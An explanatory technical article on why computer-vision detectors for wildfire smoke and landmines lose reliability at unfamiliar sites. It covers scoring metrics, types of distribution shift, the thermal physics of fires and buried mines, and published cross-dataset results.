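# Why vision-based hazard detectors fail in unfamiliar terrain, and how their reliability is measured before deployment

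## Hazard detectors, their scores and what changes at a new site

A hazard detector is a computer-vision model trained to mark where a danger appears in an image. Fire agencies, drone companies and demining researchers use or test these detectors, mostly to spot wildfire smoke in images from fixed cameras, and landmines and the heat of small fires in images from drones.

The fixed cameras sit on mountaintops and towers. ALERTCalifornia, a network that the University of California San Diego runs with the state fire agency Cal Fire and others, has nearly 1,300 of them, according to The Malibu Times' *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*. Each can sweep the full horizon about every two minutes, and the system processes more than 7 million images a day. When the detector responds to something, a red box appears around it on a command-centre screen and officials check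 it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023). *Nemo* (2022), a benchmark for smoke detection, includes a correct detection of smoke measuring only 24 by 26 pixels in a 3072 by 2048 image, about one ten-thousandth of its area.

Drones can search for a fire before it sends up an obvious column of smoke. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so a small hot patch stands out against cooler ground, day or night. Teams in the XPRIZE Wildfire competition had to find and suppress a high-risk fire within 10 minutes while avoiding decoy fires, according to XPRIZE's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026). A decoy is a harmless object or fire that organisers place in a trial to see whether a system wrongly responds to it. *Team FireSwarm Advances as One of Five Finalists In Autonomous Track*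 (2026), an announcement by the finalist FireSwarm Solutions, put the search area at 1,000 square kilometres.

Mine detection often combines thermal and visible-light cameras. A mine on the surface warms and cools at a different rate from the soil, and a thermal camera can detect the difference, while a visible-light camera supplies the detail that distinguishes mine types. Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, flew the two cameras together over 21 inert mines in Leavenworth, Kansas, and blended the images in eleven proportions. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, tested detectors on a ground robot's visible-light images of replicas of two small mines, first in Italy and then in the United States.

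### From image to alarm

A detector usually first shrinks the image to a fixed size. Lekhak and colleagues fed most of their models images of 640 by 640 pixels. At that width, the smoke in the *Nemo* example would be about 5 pixels across, so some smoke systems cut the image into tiles before shrinking it.

The pixels then pass through many layers of numerical filters. Early layers respond to edges and changes of colour, later ones to textures and shapes, and the last layers convert those responses into candidate boxes. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class of hazard. Several boxes often cover the same object, so many detectors keep the highest-scoring box and discard others that overlap it heavily.

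Detector families produce their boxes in different ways, and the differences matter at new sites. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") models predict every box and score in a single pass, which makes them fast. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions that might hold an object and then classifying and refining each one. RF-DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part before it outputs boxes.

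These detectors all learn from a large set of images in which people have drawn boxes around hazards. Training adjusts the network's weights until its boxes and scores match the human labels as closely as possible. Training does not guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a real hazard. Confirming that requires a separate check against labelled images, and the result at one site may not hold at another.

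Turning scores into alarms also requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, every box with a score above 0.5 becomes an alarm and the rest are discarded. A lower threshold catches more real hazards but also raises more false alarms from dust, fog and stones. Operators of fire detection systems generally favor a lower threshold and accept far more false positives than false negatives, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers, or ASCE (2024).

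### Scoring a detector

Testers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Many tests require an IoU of at least 0.5 and the correct class. This rule is harder to meet for small targets. If two boxes of 5 by 5 pixels are offset by only 2 pixels, the IoU is 0.43 and the detection counts as wrong.

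Each human-drawn box can match at most one detection. A match is a true positive, an unmatched detection is a false positive, and an unmatched human-drawn box is a miss. Recall is the share of real hazards the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real hazards. Outside a test, precision is much easier to observe than recall. In the first two months of Cal Fire's pilot, 77 of the 128 incidents the system flagged ahead of emergency calls were fires, a precision of 60%. That count leaves out any fires the system missed.

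Recall and precision both change with the threshold, so researchers often report average precision, which combines the results at every threshold. Suppose a test area holds four mines and a detector returns six boxes. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence score and recomputes recall and precision after each box.

| Confidence score | What the box contains | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
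| 0.95 | mine | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | mine | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | stone | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | mine | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | shadow | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | stone | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Average precision is the sum of each rise in recall multiplied by the precision at that row. Here it is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth mine contributes nothing because it never appears in the list. Some software smooths the precision-recall curve first, which changes the result slightly. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over the hazard classes. mAP@50 is the score when the required IoU is 0.5, and mAP@50:95 is the average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which is a stricter test of box placement.

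An operator, however, works at one threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 gives perfect precision but misses half the mines, while 0.6 finds three of the four with one false alarm. The average precision is 0.69 in either case. Lekhak and colleagues therefore also reported recall and precision at a single threshold per detector. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), on familiar validation images and kept it for the unfamiliar images. This is realistic because a team arriving at a new site has no labelled images for choosing a new threshold.

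The boxes that people draw can also be wrong. Lekhak and colleagues found missing, misplaced and spurious boxes in the original version of their dataset and redrew the whole set. Five YOLO models trained on the corrected boxes averaged 87.5% mAP@50 on familiar test images. The same detections averaged 43.0% when scored against the original boxes. A low score at a new site can therefore come partly from bad labelling there.

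### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training images and those that produce images after deployment. Statisticians distinguish three kinds, which need different remedies.

Covariate shift occurs when the images change but the hazard stays the same and remains as common as before. In the mine dataset, the Italian images show grass and gravel, while the American ones have different vegetation, slopes, viewing angles and distances. A butterfly mine is the same object in both countries, but the pixels around it, and often the pixels on it, are different.

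Label shift occurs when the frequency of the hazard changes but its appearance does not. For example, a detector trained on footage of fires may be used on a camera network where almost every frame shows an empty hillside. Test sets can contain this shift too. In the corrected mine dataset, about 27% of the familiar test images contain a mine, compared with about 81% of the American ones. Fewer empty images mean fewer chances for a false alarm, so the comparison probably overstates the detectors' precision in America.

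Finally, the link between appearance and hazard can change, which is called concept shift. Sonia Kastner, who heads the camera company Pano AI, recalled in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that her system once mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for smoke. A white plume is good evidence of fire on a dry ridge in August but not beside a ski run in January. If the plume looked just like smoke, unlabelled pictures of the ski run would not be enough to detect this problem, because someone would have to find out what the plume was.

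A move to a new site usually brings some mixture of all three, and a single score there does not separate them.

### Rare fires and common false alarms

Label shift can ruin precision without any change in the detector's error rates. Take 1,000 cameras and analyse one frame a minute from each. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the network produces 1.44 million frames, nearly all of them without smoke. If the detector wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of those frames, it produces about 1,440 false alarms a day. Expressed as a false alarm rate, that is 1.44 per camera per day. (For mine searches the natural unit is false alarms per hectare.)

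Real fires are far fewer. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, Phillip SeLegue of Cal Fire said that ALERTCalifornia alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any emergency call. According to KBIA, he said that 915 fires were detected before the public reported them. These figures are hard to reconcile, since more than half of 3,600 is over 1,800. Even the larger total comes to about ten fires a day across the state.

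If the same detector has a recall of 90%, a balanced test of 500 frames with smoke and 500 without would produce 450 correct alarms and, on average, half a false one, for a precision of 99.9%. In service, on a day with ten fires, it would detect nine and raise 1,440 false alarms. Counting one alarm per detected fire, its precision would be 0.6%. At ALERTCalifornia's volume of 7 million images a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 7,000 false alarms daily, and keeping them to ten would require a rate of about one in 700,000 images. A test set with a few thousand empty images is too small to establish a rate that low.

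These are counts of raw alarms, and dispatchers see fewer. Errors cluster, because a fog bank that triggers an alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next, and software can merge the repeats. The Malibu Times reports that ALERTCalifornia's system compares camera angles and verifies the location before it sends an alert. Training can also reduce false alarms. *Nemo* reports a relatively high number of false detections on a difficult set of empty images, then a significant reduction in false alarms for all its models after collages of smoky and smoke-free scenes were added to the training data.

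### Random splits and site-held-out tests

Outdoor datasets often begin as video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Gallagher and colleagues extracted a frame every 2 seconds, but if the drone is moving slowly, the same mine, tuft of grass and shadow may still appear in consecutive extracted frames.

Suppose a team shuffles such frames and uses 80% for training and 20% for testing. A test frame has no immediate neighbour in the training set only if both of its neighbours are also in the test set, which has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of happening. The other 96% of test frames have a nearly identical image in the training set. A detector can then score well by recognising ground it saw in training, so its score is a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere.

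A separate test set does not remove the problem if its images come from the same place as the training images. Gallagher and colleagues' test set has 1,320 images, but these are 120 pictures in eleven blends each, all from the same Kansas location as the training images. Assigning each video entirely to the training set or the test set keeps near-identical frames from appearing in both, but the soil, season and camera may still match.

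A site-held-out test uses images from places that contributed nothing to training. Lekhak and colleagues ran one by training 35 detector configurations on the Italian images, choosing each one's final weights and threshold on Italian validation images, and only then scoring them on the American set. The selection step is easy to get wrong. A team that tries twenty versions and keeps whichever does best at the held-out site has used that site for selection, even if it trained on no images from there. Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier drone study of butterfly mines that shows how much withholding can matter: accuracy was 99.3% on a partially withheld test set and 71.5% on a completely withheld one.

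### Four views on establishing reliability

Many dataset builders focus on collecting more varied training images. *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* (2026) lists limited geographic diversity among the constraints on smoke detection, and Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026) claim strong results across datasets for a worldwide collection in *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*. Another approach estimates a detector's performance from unlabelled images of the new site, for instance by comparing its confidence scores there with those on familiar ground. Supporters of live field trials want to test the whole system on hazards outdoors, where even a well-funded entrant can fail. Anduril Industries missed its first two test fires at the XPRIZE finals in Alaska, as Mouallem recounts in *How to win an XPRIZE* (2026). The most cautious approach is to limit a detector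 to stated operating conditions and keep checking it in use, with people confirming its alarms. The Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026) describes a similar check in Arizona, where analysts ruled out cloud and dust before passing on a smoke alert.

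## How wind, slope, smoke and light change the image, and why trained models fail on it

All four approaches can fail for two reasons. Terrain and weather can weaken or erase a hazard's signal before it reaches the camera, and a trained model can misread a signal the camera recorded clearly. The physical causes are easiest to follow in thermal images, because the temperature of everything in the frame changes through the day.

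### What a thermal camera measures

A thermal camera converts the infrared radiation it receives into a temperature or a shade of grey, but only part of that radiation comes from the object in view. *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing*, a review of the technique, lists three sources: the object's own emission, radiation from the surroundings that the object reflects, and emission from the air in between. In *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection*, a study of thermal imaging of concrete, the sum is

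W = ετσT₀⁴ + (1 − ε)τσTᵣ⁴ + (1 − τ)σTₐ⁴

where T₀, Tᵣ and Tₐ are the absolute temperatures of the object, the reflected surroundings and the air, and σ is a physical constant. Emissivity, ε, is the radiation a surface emits as a share of the most that any surface could emit at that temperature. It is close to 1 for soil and leaves and much lower for bare metal. The last term, τ, is the share of radiation that gets through the air to the camera.

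Emissivity alone can create a false object. Suppose a metal lid with an emissivity of 0.2 lies on soil under a clear sky with an effective temperature of 250 K, and both lid and soil are at 300 K (27 °C). If the air absorbs nothing, the lid sends out as much radiation as a perfect emitter at about 262 K, so a camera set for soil would show it at −11 °C.

Air also weakens real contrasts. If it transmits only 70% of the radiation, about 70% of the difference between a mine and its background reaches the sensor, and the loss grows with distance and humidity.

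### A small fire inside a large pixel

A pixel records the average radiation from the patch of ground it covers. If a fire fills a fraction f of that patch, the pixel's radiance (the radiation it receives per unit of area, angle and wavelength) is

L = f × B(λ, T of the fire) + (1 − f) × B(λ, T of the ground)

This mixed-pixel formula leaves out reflection, losses in the air and differences in emissivity. B comes from Planck's law, which gives the radiance of a perfect emitter at wavelength λ and temperature T:

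B(λ, T) = (2hc² / λ⁵) / (exp(hc / λkT) − 1)

Here h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. According to *Reporting of thermography parameters in biology*, the wavelength matters a great deal, and most commercial thermal cameras work in only one of two bands, mid-wave (2–5 micrometres) or long-wave (8–14 micrometres).

The thermal camera that Gallagher and colleagues flew over their mines has 336 pixels across a 45-degree field of view. From 100 metres up, each pixel would cover about 25 by 25 centimetres of ground, and a glowing patch of 6 square centimetres would fill about 1% of that area. The table gives the result for a fire at 1,000 K on ground at 300 K.

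| | At 10 micrometres | At 4 micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| Fire's radiance relative to the ground | 37 | 4,540 |
| Mixed pixel's radiance relative to the ground | 1.36 | 46 |
| Apparent temperature of the pixel | 320 K (47 °C) | 441 K (168 °C) |
| Radiance of rock at 320 K relative to the ground | 1.35 | 2.1 |

This fire is nearly indistinguishable from sun-warmed rock in a long-wave image, but more than 20 times as bright as the rock in a mid-wave image. Even a fire filling 0.1% of the pixel would raise the mid-wave radiance to about 5.5 times the background, while adding only 2 K to the long-wave reading.

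A long-wave camera can make up some of this by flying lower. At 50 metres, the same fire fills 4% of a pixel and reads about 368 K, which is hotter than any rock gets in sunlight. But the camera then covers a narrower strip of ground on each pass, which matters to a team with 1,000 square kilometres to search. Mid-wave cameras avoid this trade-off, but they usually need cooled sensors, which are heavier and more expensive. They also pick up more sunlight. At 4 micrometres, a 300 K surface that reflects a fifth of the light from an overhead sun reflects about as much radiation as it emits, and a glint from water or a metal roof can be far brighter. A mid-wave system therefore still needs a way to reject glints.

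### The daily heating cycle and thermal crossover

Mines have no heat source, so their thermal contrast depends on the sun. A buried mine usually conducts heat less well than the soil around it. During the day, it slows the downward flow of heat, so the thin layer of soil above it becomes warmer than its surroundings. At night, it slows the upward flow of heat from deeper ground, and the same layer becomes cooler than its surroundings. The contrast passes through zero between these two states, which is called thermal crossover and normally happens at least twice a day.

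Khanafer and Vafai (2002), in *Thermal Analysis of Buried Land Mines Over a Diurnal Cycle*, simulated the daily temperature cycle for an anti-tank mine buried 7.6 centimetres deep in dry sandy gravel. At 6:00 the soil over the mine was cooler than the soil nearby, and by midday it was warmer. The contrast disappeared at about 19:00 and returned by 21:00. At a depth of 15.2 centimetres, the mine produced no direct signature at the surface.

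Other calculations for deep mines give very small contrasts. *Modeling Transient Temperature Distributions Around Landmines in Homogenous Bare Soils* (Simunek, Hendrickx and Borchers, 2001) simulated an anti-tank mine buried 15 centimetres deep in six soil textures, wet and dry, under July conditions in Kuwait and Sarajevo. The largest surface contrast over the day ranged from 0.16 °C to 0.63 °C. Many thermal cameras can detect a difference of about 0.05 °C, but the temperature of bare soil varies from one spot to the next by more than the contrast the mine produces.

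A mine on the surface exchanges heat directly with the sun and air, so its contrast is larger and lasts longer. Khanafer and Vafai cite an earlier experiment in which surface targets remained visible for all 24 hours, while buried ones were visible only around sunrise and sunset.

Published advice on the best time of day for detection varies. Butt, Naveed and Javed (2024), in *UAV-based detection of landmines using infrared thermography*, report nearly 88% accuracy, with their best results in the evening. *UAVs to detect dangerous butterfly landmines* quotes researchers who found that the small plastic PFM-1 "butterfly" mine warms faster than the ground and stands out for several hours in the early morning. In *Modernizing Environmental Signature Physics for Target Detection*, the US Army researchers Clausen, Felt and colleagues (2022) recall that in an earlier phase of their work, deeply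 buried objects became easy to see under very strong sun, above 900 watts per square metre. These results need not conflict, since the mines, depths and soils differed, but a team cannot assume that the best hour at one site is the best at another.

Researchers also sometimes name crossover as a cause without having measured it. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that it explains why their detectors averaged 73.3% mAP@50 at noon in May, compared with 91.0% at noon in January, but they inferred this from the scores, not from mine temperatures. Crossover would remove the thermal contrast at every height, yet at 5 metres the detectors scored almost the same in both months, 95.4% in January and 95.0% in May. The May score fell sharply only at greater heights, to 45.5% at 20 metres. Crossover may still have contributed, because the visible-light half of the blended images could have compensated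 for it at 5 metres, but the data do not isolate its effect.

### Soil moisture and vegetation

Water changes how quickly soil stores and conducts heat, which can shift the crossover as well as weaken the contrast. In Simunek and colleagues' simulation of sandy loam in Kuwait, the contrast in wet soil peaked at about 9:00 and 21:00 and vanished at about 3:00 and 15:00. In dry soil it peaked at about 3:00 and 15:00, so a survey timed for that peak would have found no contrast after rain. The researchers concluded that a single thermal pass over a real minefield is highly risky, and that monitoring the same ground for at least twelve hours would be safer.

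It is less clear whether wet soil strengthens or weakens the contrast overall. In the Kuwait simulations, it strengthened the contrast in all six soil textures. In the Sarajevo simulations, it strengthened the contrast in three and weakened it in three, by at most 0.04 °C. Clausen and colleagues report that in Army tests with real buried objects in New Hampshire and at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, wetter soil usually made the objects harder to see. The results may differ because the simulation ignored evaporation and assumed that water in the soil did not move, while real soil dries unevenly and develops cool patches.

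In *MineInsight*, Malizia, Hamesse and colleagues (2025) recorded how much the background can change within one afternoon. They drove a ground robot with several cameras along three short, leaf-covered tracks under constant cloud. The track they recorded from 13:00 had a nearly uniform thermal background. On the next, from 15:15, gaps in the leaves exposed moist soil at a different temperature from the litter. The last track, at twilight, showed a mixture of warm and cool patches as soil and foliage cooled at different rates. Air temperature stayed between 12.5 °C and 13.6 °C across all three, so logging it alone would not have revealed these differences.

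Vegetation also hides mines. Leaves block visible light and most of the infrared from beneath them, so a camera above a fully covered mine records the temperature of the leaves, and recall falls. Sparse grass hides only parts of the mine, but the visible pieces may not resemble the whole objects in the training images.

### Wind

Wind affects smoke most. A plume that rises at 5 metres per second in a 10-metre-per-second wind travels two metres sideways for every metre it climbs. If the fire is in a valley 200 metres below the ridge line, the smoke first clears the ridge about 400 metres downwind of the flames. A camera on the far side would then see a low, slanting smear that is not directly above the fire, whereas the detector's training images may mostly show upright columns.

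Wind also thins the plume. If a fire gives off smoke at a steady rate, doubling the wind speed halves the amount of smoke in each metre of plume. If the smoke originally hid 63% of the light from the hillside behind it, half as much smoke along the line of sight would hide only 39%. Against bright haze, that could make the plume invisible. But strong wind can also make a fire burn harder and produce more smoke, so the plume is not always fainter on a windy day.

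Wind changes a thermal image by carrying heat away from surfaces. If a rock loses 15 watts per square metre for each degree above air temperature in a light breeze, and 30 in a stronger one, the same sunshine will warm it only half as far above air temperature in the stronger breeze. This makes fires easier to find, because the warm rocks fade while a 1,000 K flame stays far hotter than its surroundings. But it makes surface mines harder to detect, because it reduces the contrast that the detector needs.

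In the Army tests, however, Clausen and colleagues list wind speed among the variables that had little effect on the visibility of buried objects at both sites. The soil above a buried object and the soil beside it face the same wind, so they may have cooled together. Wind disturbs plants more easily. A report from CRREL, the Army laboratory behind those tests, describes how long summer grass blows about, exposing first its sun-warmed tips and then its shaded lower parts, which changes the radiation reaching the sensor. In that report, midwinter snow cover was the steadiest background.

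### Slope

Many drones hold their height relative to the take-off point. If a drone flies level at 60 metres above that point and the ground rises by 30 metres, the drone is only 30 metres above the ground. Objects below then appear twice as long and wide as they would from 60 metres, and cover four times as many pixels. If the ground drops by 30 metres instead, the drone is 90 metres up and objects shrink to two-thirds of their width at 60 metres. A drone can correct for this with a terrain map or a laser rangefinder, though map errors and tall vegetation still leave some variation.

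Slope also changes the viewing angle. When a camera tilted 45 degrees below the horizontal views a flat, round mine on a 30-degree slope facing it, the mine looks almost round, with its short axis 97% as long as its long one. On the opposite side of the valley, where the slope faces away, that figure drops to 26%, and the mine looks so narrow that a few stalks of grass could cover it.

Slopes also heat unevenly. In the northern hemisphere, an east-facing slope warms early and a north-facing one may stay in shade for most of the day, so different parts of one image can reach crossover at different times. Khanafer and Vafai simulated a mine under a flat patch of ground surrounded by small bumps. The bumps produced warm and cool spots that resembled mines, even though nothing was buried under them.

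Terrain hides whole areas from fixed cameras. A mountaintop camera has no view of the ground behind the next ridge, so a fire there stays out of sight until its smoke rises high enough to be seen over the ridge. This delay depends on the wind and the shape of the valley, and no change to the detector can shorten it.

### Smoke, haze and low sun

Smoke blocks visible light more than long-wave infrared because most of its particles are less than a micrometre across, which is close to the wavelengths of visible light but much smaller than the infrared wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Suppose a layer of smoke lets through 2% of visible light, and its optical depth, which increases in proportion to its thickness, is a tenth as large for long-wave infrared. About 68% of the infrared would get through, so a drone with a thermal camera could find flames that smoke hides from its ordinary camera.

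But with ten times as much of the same smoke, the infrared would also drop to 2%. Hot smoke emits its own radiation and can blur the outline of the fire below. Large ash particles and water droplets scatter long-wave infrared much more than fine smoke does. According to Clausen and colleagues, the droplets in fog, mist and cloud measure 2 to 20 micrometres, a size that scatters long-wave infrared effectively. So a thermal camera that works well through smoke at a test site may be of little use in coastal fog. Because thin, cooled smoke is nearly transparent in the infrared, networks that search for smoke itself rely mainly on visible light.

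In visible light, however, many things look like smoke. *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection* (Gaba, 2025) describes smog, haze and cloud in images from the ALERTCalifornia cameras that share the colour and texture of smoke and merge with the plumes. Haze and dust also brighten sharply when the sun is low and nearly in front of the camera, because small particles scatter most light forward. The same plume can look white against a dark forest and grey against a bright sky. If the training images come mostly from the middle of the day, they include few examples of either effect at its strongest.

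When the sun is low, shadows cool the ground they cover, and a cool patch remains in the thermal image for a while after the shadow moves, with no visible object causing it. Warm patches also persist after sunset. Cloud evens out the heating, which leaves fewer false spots but also makes a mine stand out less.

### How a trained model misreads the image

Training reinforces any pattern that separates the labelled hazards from everything else, even one unrelated to the hazard. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a pattern that happens to accompany the hazard in the training set. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 smoke images show a dry brown ridge, and 900 of 1,000 smoke-free images show a green one. A classifier that used only the colour of the ridge would be right on 90% of these images, but it would miss smoke from a fire in green spring vegetation. Real detectors also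 use features of the hazard itself, so the failure is usually partial. Bounding boxes do not prevent shortcut learning, because the filters that score a box also respond to pixels around it.

A related problem appeared when Gaba trained models to mark smoke pixel by pixel, using synthetic images made by pasting smoke onto smoke-free scenes. The models did well on these images but marked only part of the smoke in real ones. Gaba suggests that the pasted smoke stood out more sharply from its background than real smoke does. If so, the models had learned to depend on contrast that real plumes often lack. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not separate the effect of contrast from other differences between the synthetic and real images.

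Many false alarms have a simpler cause: the training data contains too few hard negatives. These are harmless images that resemble the hazard, such as a fog bank for a smoke detector or a jar lid for a mine detector. Ordinary images without a hazard teach a model little about them. If 20 of 10,000 hazard-free training images show fog and the model gets all 20 wrong, its error rate on the hazard-free images is only 0.2%, so training does little to correct the mistake. At a foggy site, the model could face similar images for half the year. Malizia and colleagues tried to address this problem by placing 20 common objects, including cans, bottles and a sponge, among 15 types of inert mine. Of the six earlier mine datasets they compare with their own, five contain only one type of mine. Training on one of those five doesn't teach a detector to distinguish between types of mine or, in many cases,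 between a mine and a drinks can.

Models can also fail when a mine appears at an unfamiliar size, because they learn what mines look like at the sizes in their training images. Modern detectors process several scales at once, but they can still miss an object well outside that range. If a drone flies too close to a hillside, for example, recall may fall even though the images show each mine in more detail than usual. Adding enlarged and reduced copies of the training images can help in this case because the detail is present.

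Cameras capture less detail from greater heights. In Gallagher and colleagues' thermal images, a 10-centimetre mine is about 8 pixels wide from 5 metres and only 2 from 20 metres. Their detectors' recall fell from 76.6% to 41.3% between those heights. The team collected data at heights from 5 to 30 metres, so unfamiliar object sizes are probably not the main explanation. With thermal images alone, mAP@50 fell from 81.6% to 32.4%, while with visible-light images, which had a much higher resolution, it fell only from 95.0% to 87.6%.

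Some failures begin in the camera's software. A thermal sensor typically records thousands of levels, but many systems save images with only 256 shades of grey. Automatic gain control sets the temperature range those shades cover, based on what is in the frame. If the scene runs from 10 °C to 30 °C and the camera stretches it evenly, a mine 2 °C warmer than the soil differs from it by about 25 shades. If a small fire or a hot engine at 150 °C enters the frame, the range grows to 140 degrees and the same mine differs from the soil by fewer than 4 shades. If the whole frame spans only 2 °C, sensor noise of 0.05 °C grows to about 6 shades and can form blotches that look like objects. Many cameras reduce these effects with more elaborate methods that ignore a few extreme pixels. But a model trained on such images still learns from shades that can represent different temperatures in different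 frames.

Confidence scores do not reliably indicate these failures. Many detectors convert an internal value z into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.88 when z is 2 and 0.98 when z is 4. An unfamiliar pattern that activates the same filters twice as strongly as a real mine can therefore score higher than the mine. The formula does not account for how much the image differs from the training data, and a detector with only hazard classes has no output for unfamiliar input.

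Confidence can also fall on new images. Gaba notes that models trained on synthetic images tend to be confident on those and unsure on real ones. AdvEnt, one method in the study, trains the model to be as confident on real images as on synthetic ones. This can improve the predictions, but it can also remove the warning that low confidence provides, because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

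### Lost signals and misread signals

More training can fix a failure only if something in the recorded image distinguishes the hazard from its surroundings. The table applies this condition to several of the cases above.

| Case | Is a usable signal in the image? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Buried mine at thermal crossover | No | Another pass several hours later |
| Fire behind a ridge, before its smoke rises | No | A camera with a different line of sight |
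| Mine fully covered by leaves | Little or none | A different sensor, such as a metal detector |
| Fire in 1% of a long-wave pixel, among warm rocks | Yes, but the rocks give the same one | A mid-wave camera or a lower flight |
| Mine faded by automatic gain control | In the sensor data, perhaps not in the saved file | Saving the full range of sensor values |
| Visible mine on unfamiliar gravel | Yes | Training images with more kinds of ground |
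| Fog that looks like smoke in one frame | Sometimes | Hard negatives, or a sequence of frames |

Clausen and colleagues recall that subtracting thermal images taken at different times revealed buried objects that were not visible in any single frame. Images taken over a day may therefore contain a signal that no single image shows, and a model that processes frames one at a time cannot use it.

Testers can often tell which kind of failure occurred. If they know where a missed mine lies, they can compare the raw pixel values there with the variation in the ground nearby. A difference of 0.3 °C is unlikely to reveal the mine in a single frame if the soil varies by 1 °C over similar distances. Testers can also copy the missed object into a familiar background without leaving visible edges. If the detector then finds it, the object's pixels contained enough information and the new surroundings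 caused the miss. If the detector still misses it, the cause is less clear, because the object might be too faint or the model might never have learned that view of it.

A detector can get worse if its developers treat a mine that is missing from the image as one the model misread. Suppose a team draws boxes at the known position of every test mine, including those that leaves or crossover have made invisible. Training then penalises the model for failing to detect objects that are not in the image. The model can reduce that penalty only by using patterns in the surroundings, such as disturbed soil or regular spacing between mines, so the extra labels teach it new shortcuts.

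## How far performance falls at places not in the training data

To measure the effect of a new place, researchers need to score the same detector both at places that supplied training images and at places that did not, ideally with nothing else changed between the two tests. In most published studies, the camera, season, mix of images or labelling changes along with the place, and several report only one of the two scores.

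### Wildfire models on a second dataset

In June 2026, Hamdan and colleagues published scores for eight models trained on their worldwide collection, the Global Wildfire Prevention Dataset (GWFP). They tested each model on GWFP and a separate public dataset, FlameVision. The models are classifiers, which decide whether an image shows fire or smoke but do not draw a box around it. Accuracy is the share of images they classify correctly.

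| Model | Accuracy on GWFP | Accuracy on FlameVision | F1 on GWFP | F1 on FlameVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 85.2% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.5% | 87.4% | 92.4% | 77.2% |
| Swin Transformer | 94.6% | 82.1% | 94.5% | 61.2% |
| ResNet18 | 95.0% | 82.3% | 94.9% | 63.0% |
| ResNet50 | 94.7% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 81.9% |
| HTE-ResNet18 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
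| HTE-ResNet50 | 95.2% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 86.4% |
| HTE-ResNet50, 3D | 93.3% | 90.7% | 92.4% | 87.4% |

The HTE models are the team's own versions of ResNet, with an added step that mixes information from across the image.

All eight models did worse on FlameVision. On average, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 87.4% and F1 from 93.5% to 78.0%. MobileNetV2 lost only 1.6 points of accuracy, while ResNet18 lost 12.7. The GWFP scores did not indicate which models would lose most. ResNet18 had the second-highest accuracy on GWFP and the second-lowest on FlameVision, while MobileNetV2 went from second-lowest to second-highest. Comparisons of many more models often find that those scoring higher on the original dataset also score higher on the new one. With only eight models and one score for each, some of the change in ranking could be chance.

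Part of the fall in F1 could come from how it was measured. Hamdan and colleagues describe FlameVision as 5,000 smoke images and 3,600 images without fire, so 58% of the images are positive. With that mix, a model with 82.1% accuracy would have an F1 of at least 82%, even if every error were a missed fire. The Swin Transformer's F1 was 61.2%, so the team must have tested on a different mix of images or calculated F1 in another way.

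The GWFP scores may also be too high. The team trained on 80% of the images and videos and validated on the other 20%. They split the data before cutting the frames into smaller pieces, so overlapping pieces of one frame could not end up in both sets. But they did not split by site, and GWFP includes images from HPWREN, a network of fixed cameras in Southern California. The same hillside could therefore appear in both sets. When choosing the second dataset, FlameVision, the team rejected two candidates because those also use HPWREN images. FlameVision still differs from GWFP in more than place, since it includes indoor scenes and other people took and labelled its pictures.

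### Smoke in Finland and Australia

The April 2026 tests in *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* come closer to a site-held-out test. The researchers trained one SegFormer model, which marks smoke pixel by pixel, on the 6,144 images in SmokeSeg, all from the United States. They trained another on a random sample of about 5,000 images from several countries. They then tested both models on drone footage of four controlled burns in Finland and on AusSmoke, their new Australian collection. They had left both test sets out of the international sample. IoU here compares areas of smoke pixels instead of boxes.

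| Training images | IoU in Finland | IoU in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 72.8% | 39.3% |
| Several countries | 78.8% | 47.0% |

Training on American images gave better results in Finland than in Australia, more likely because of the size of the smoke than because of the location. Judging from the reported pixel errors, smoke fills roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Finnish images but only about 0.5% to 1% of the Australian ones. Small plumes are harder to segment everywhere. A SegFormer trained on the full international collection, including Australian images, reached an IoU of 79.6% on large plumes and 61.7% on small ones.

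Those last two figures also give a rough idea of the drop, which the study could not measure directly because it included no model trained on a similar number of Finnish or Australian images. The international sample's 78.8% in Finland is close to the full model's 79.6% on large plumes, so there may have been little or no drop. Its 47.0% in Australia is about 15 points below the full model's score on small plumes, but part of that gap is probably because the full model was trained on nearly 60,000 images, about twelve times as many.

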